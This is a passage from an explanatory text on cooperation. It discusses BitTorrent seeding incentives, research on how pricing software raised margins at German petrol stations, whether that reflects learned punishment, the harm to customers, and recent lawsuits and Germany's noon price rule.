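Once Ann has the whole file, the other members have nothing left to withhold from her. If she keeps uploading, the swarm benefits, but her own marginal return is zero, which is lower than in any public goods game with a positive r.

Tit-for-tat cannot help here, because Ann's program has no downloads to rank its neighbours by. Cohen's version instead favoured the neighbours it could upload to fastest. He reports that people often stopped uploading as soon as their download finished, although others considered it polite to continue. The standard program kept uploading until the user closed its window, so many people contributed simply because they were away from their computers.

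The swarm depends on members who have the complete file, particularly when the file is new. If only one member has it and can upload 128 kilobytes per second, newcomers can't download faster than that, however well they reciprocate among themselves. If that member leaves too early, some pieces may disappear. Cohen's program reduces this risk by copying the rarest pieces first, but it doesn't reward members who have the complete file for staying.

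### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Simulated sellers have learned to keep prices high, but it is unclear whether threats sustain those prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar effect among German petrol stations, for which pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change immediately to a public database, so the researchers could follow prices nationwide from 2016 to 2018.

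The researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks. This method identified 3,323 adopters, and more than half of the sudden changes came in the spring and summer of 2017.

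Stations that adopted the software also tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, which could itself affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations of the same brand that had adopted. That share should reflect support from the brand's head office rather than conditions near the station.

The table shows the estimated change in the margin over wholesale prices and taxes. Without the software, this margin was about 8 cents per litre. The first two rows are for the adopting station and the last two are for the average of both stations.

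| Stations in the postcode | Which adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Two or more | The station measured | 0.9 |
| Two | Only one | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Two | Both | 3.2 |

The last figure is an increase of about 38 per cent. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises a revised version of the study, which used four signs of adoption and found an increase of almost 40 per cent in markets with two or three stations where all had adopted. The final version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) confirms that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

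In the 2021 version, margins rose gradually in markets where both stations had adopted. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months and 1.2 cents higher in the next six, though neither change was significant at the 5 per cent level. After a year, they were 3.9 cents higher.

When both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one would follow the other's price cut within five minutes also rose by 18 percentage points, but the chance that it would follow a price rise did not change significantly. In markets without the software, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about 10 per cent of days. This practically stopped once both stations had adopted the software.

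### What prices can show about punishment

These findings fit a strategy that deters undercutting by responding to it immediately. Two other explanations fit them less well. If the software had only become better at predicting demand or tracking costs, stations without a local competitor should have gained too. If it had failed to learn how to compete, margins should have been high from the start.

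But prices alone cannot show that a price cut was a punishment. A station loses customers when its rival becomes cheaper, so it may match the lower price to win them back. Simulated sellers also cut their prices after a rival raised its own, which was one reason to doubt that they were punishing each other. The German measure would miss this pattern because it counts only whether a station raises its price after a rival does.

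In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay show that fast automated pricing can also support high prices without punishment or any other collusive strategy. If a station's software reliably matches its rival's current price within minutes, the rival gains little by undercutting, whatever either charged in the past. Their model also predicts that prices can rise when only one firm has the faster technology. Assad and colleagues found no such increase in Germany, which counts against that version of the explanation, but speed may still affect prices when both stations have the software.

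The year's delay is weaker evidence of learned punishment than it first appears. Stations that began changing their prices more often made about nine changes a day, or roughly 3,300 a year, but even the fastest simulated sellers needed tens of thousands of rounds to learn. If the German software learned to punish within a year, it must have learned in a different way or started with useful data. Clark and Ershov report that suppliers train their software on past prices and sales before stations use it, but that the suppliers disclose little about how it works.

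The estimate of 3.2 cents for two-station markets is also imprecise. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. Mistakes in identifying adopters add to the uncertainty, though the researchers expect them to make the effect look smaller than it is.

These studies provide little evidence about large groups. When there are only two stations, a matching price cut takes customers only from the station that cut first, but when there are ten, it can also take customers from the eight that kept their prices high. The stations then have the same difficulty in targeting a punishment as members of a public goods game. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most research on algorithmic collusion covers markets with two sellers. The petrol and BitTorrent studies also did not involve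 groups of language-model agents that share a resource.

### When cooperation harms people outside the group

The payoffs in a public goods game include only the members' gains and losses. These may be all that matter when farmers maintain a canal, but when petrol stations cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. Prices in two-station markets rose by an estimated 4 cents per litre, or 2 euros per 50-litre tank, when both stations adopted the software.

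Changes that help a group cooperate can therefore be harmful. Accurate information about each member's moves makes defection easier to deter, whether the members are clearing a canal or fixing a price. Germany began publishing petrol prices in 2013 so that drivers could find the cheapest station, but the same data let pricing software monitor competitors perfectly. Similarly, a strategy that recovers quickly from accidental defections would benefit the users of a file-sharing program but harm customers if pricing software used it.

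Competition law doesn't usually forbid this kind of cooperation if it arises without an agreement. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities have looked for communication between competitors, and that in most countries a firm would not break the law just by adopting pricing software on its own. They suggest that authorities could instead test the software in simulated markets and flag any program that answers price cuts with a trigger strategy. Such a test would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary price matching, which is also difficult with the German data.

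*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) lists among its references a 2025 European Commission call for tenders on modern pricing and the risks of collusion. In June 2026, drivers in California filed a proposed class action alleging that petrol retailers including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP used an AI pricing tool to raise prices illegally (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026). The retailers allegedly handed confidential data and pricing decisions to one supplier, Kalibrate (Law360, *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*). If that is true, the supplier could have coordinated prices directly, without the programs having to learn any punishment.

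Since April 2026, German fuel stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, and authorities had penalised hundreds of stations for violations by July, as Tageblatt's *Hunderte Tankstellen wegen Preisverstößen bestraft* (2026) reports. In theory, the rule could help or hurt drivers. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon can't raise it again until the next day, so drivers benefit from the cut for longer. But if a rival matches the cut, both stations are stuck with the lower price, which makes undercutting riskier.

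Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's first evaluation found that prices had become steadier during the day but probably not lower. By September, politicians were already debating whether to abolish the rule, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).
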